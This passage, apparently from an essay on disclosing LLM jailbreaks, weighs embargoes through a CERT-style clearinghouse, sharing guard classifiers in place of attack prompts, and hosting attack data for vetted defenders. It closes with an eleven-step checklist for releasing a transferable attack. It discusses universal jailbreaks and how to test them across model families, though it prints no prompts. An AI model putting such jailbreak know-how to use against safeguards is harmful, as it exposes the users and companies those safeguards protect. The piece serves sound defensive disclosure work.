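The best-known compromise comes from cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Gleave of FAR.AI want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under an embargo with a time limit. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. Both find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have a personal interest in easier disclosure.

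The main bug bounties currently require confidentiality agreements that can prevent researchers from ever publishing their findings and may prevent them from warning another company with the same weakness.

An embargo is worthwhile only if a developer can produce a fix before it ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of attack from a few examples. The Rapid Response results support their view for variations of an attack the guard has seen. Google may be right about the underlying weakness, since such updates do little against new techniques.

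The strongest objection to an embargo is that it doesn't protect companies that run their own copy of a model. Nobody patches the boiler company's model during those weeks, and its two developers learn of the attack on publication day, at the same time as the attackers. In the break-even model from the last section, the embargo can cut the repair time to zero for products on hosted models but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The finder can reduce this problem by also notifying the vendors of hosted filters and the maintainers of open guards, who could release updates before the attack becomes public, so that self-hosting companies would at least have something to install on the first day.

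### Sharing a filter in place of the attacks

The finder can also train a guard classifier on the attacks and publish only the guard. 0DIN's guard missed far more attacks when trained without the company's private collection, which suggests that a guard can pass on much of the benefit of such a collection without revealing the attacks.

Releasing a filter without the attack lets anyone who already has the attack test and adjust it against the filter, but defenders can't check whether the filter works. The boiler company wouldn't know whether the filter stops the attack on its own assistant, with its own system prompt, and it couldn't add refund requests to the training examples.

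Sharing rules that match the text of known attacks takes fewer resources than sharing a trained model, but the rules reveal part of the text they match. They also work much less well on altered attacks, as happened in the Rapid Response experiments.

The finder could instead offer to run the attacks on a test copy provided by the developer, then report the success rate and the classes of attack that worked. This keeps the prompts private, but each test takes the finder's time, so it would probably need funding to reach more than a few dozen companies.

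### Hosting the data for vetted defenders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could securely host datasets that labs use to train their classifiers. They describe this as sharing between labs, but a host could admit smaller developers too after checking that they are real companies with a product to protect.

Sharing the data with enough recipients to make a difference would make a leak very likely. For example, if each recipient independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the data each year, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 3% with six recipients, as in the Forum, and over 99% with 1,000. With 1,000 recipients, the first leak would come after about ten weeks on average.

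Ten weeks could still be useful, because a small team that has automated most of its update cycle can retrain a guard in about a week. The chance of a leak in the first four weeks would be about one in three, so 1,000 small developers would usually get a head start that publication doesn't give them. But unlike the end of an embargo, a leak can go unnoticed, so the host should plan to publish after a few months and not assume that the data will stay private.

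The host could avoid most of the risk by letting companies train on its computers and take away only the finished guard. The companies could add their own examples, which a ready-made filter doesn't allow, and the host could test the guard on the held-out attacks. I think this is the most promising arrangement for smaller developers, although I know of no working example, and someone would have to pay for the computers and staff.

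It's also unclear who should run it. Meserole advises policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. That works for organisations that already have those relationships. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a new third party, but they also point to a possible middle course. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on the labs' cooperation. It only handles reporting, so somebody would still have to get the data to small developers.

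### A checklist for releasing a transferable attack

1. **Find out who is vulnerable.** Run the attack on several model families, including open-weight models that smaller developers fine-tune, and on the common open guards. Use requests that the product must refuse but that would harm nobody.
2. **Search for it.** Spend a few hours in papers, code repositories and forums. If the technique is already there, withholding the prompts mostly slows down defenders.
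3. **Check the worst use.** Test, or ask a specialist organisation to test, whether the attack gets a model to give real help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. If it does, don't publish prompts or code while models remain vulnerable. Report it privately and publish at most the class of attack and the results.
4. **Try to fix it.** Train an open guard on some variants and test it on altered ones. If many still get through, publication will warn defenders without giving them a repair, and the attack needs a longer delay.
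5. **Read agreements before signing.** A bounty's confidentiality terms may forbid a later paper or a warning to the other affected companies.
6. **Notify everyone who can ship a fix, on the same day.** The list should include the model developers, filter vendors and guard maintainers.
7. **Set a publication date and say what would change it.** Otherwise a developer that never answers can delay the release forever. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. The older practice in cybersecurity was an embargo of a few months.
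8. **Package the release for a team of two.** Include attack templates with harmless test requests, similar-looking harmless prompts to limit over-refusal, a short script that runs the test, and the date on which each attack last worked on each model. Choose a licence that lets companies test and train commercial products.
9. **Leave out what defenders don't need.** Harmful answers from the models are the clearest case, and a developer can usually test with its own forbidden requests. Removing the harmful requests doesn't make a universal jailbreak safe to publish, because an attacker can put them back.
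10. **If access is limited, write conditions that a small company can meet.** A company registration and a description of the product are easier to provide than a publication record. State how long approval takes, and publish a version without the prompts for everyone else.
11. **Rerun the attack after release.** Test the same models after a month and again after six, and publish which ones have changed. Small developers can use this to choose a provider, and it would show whether publication led to any fixes.
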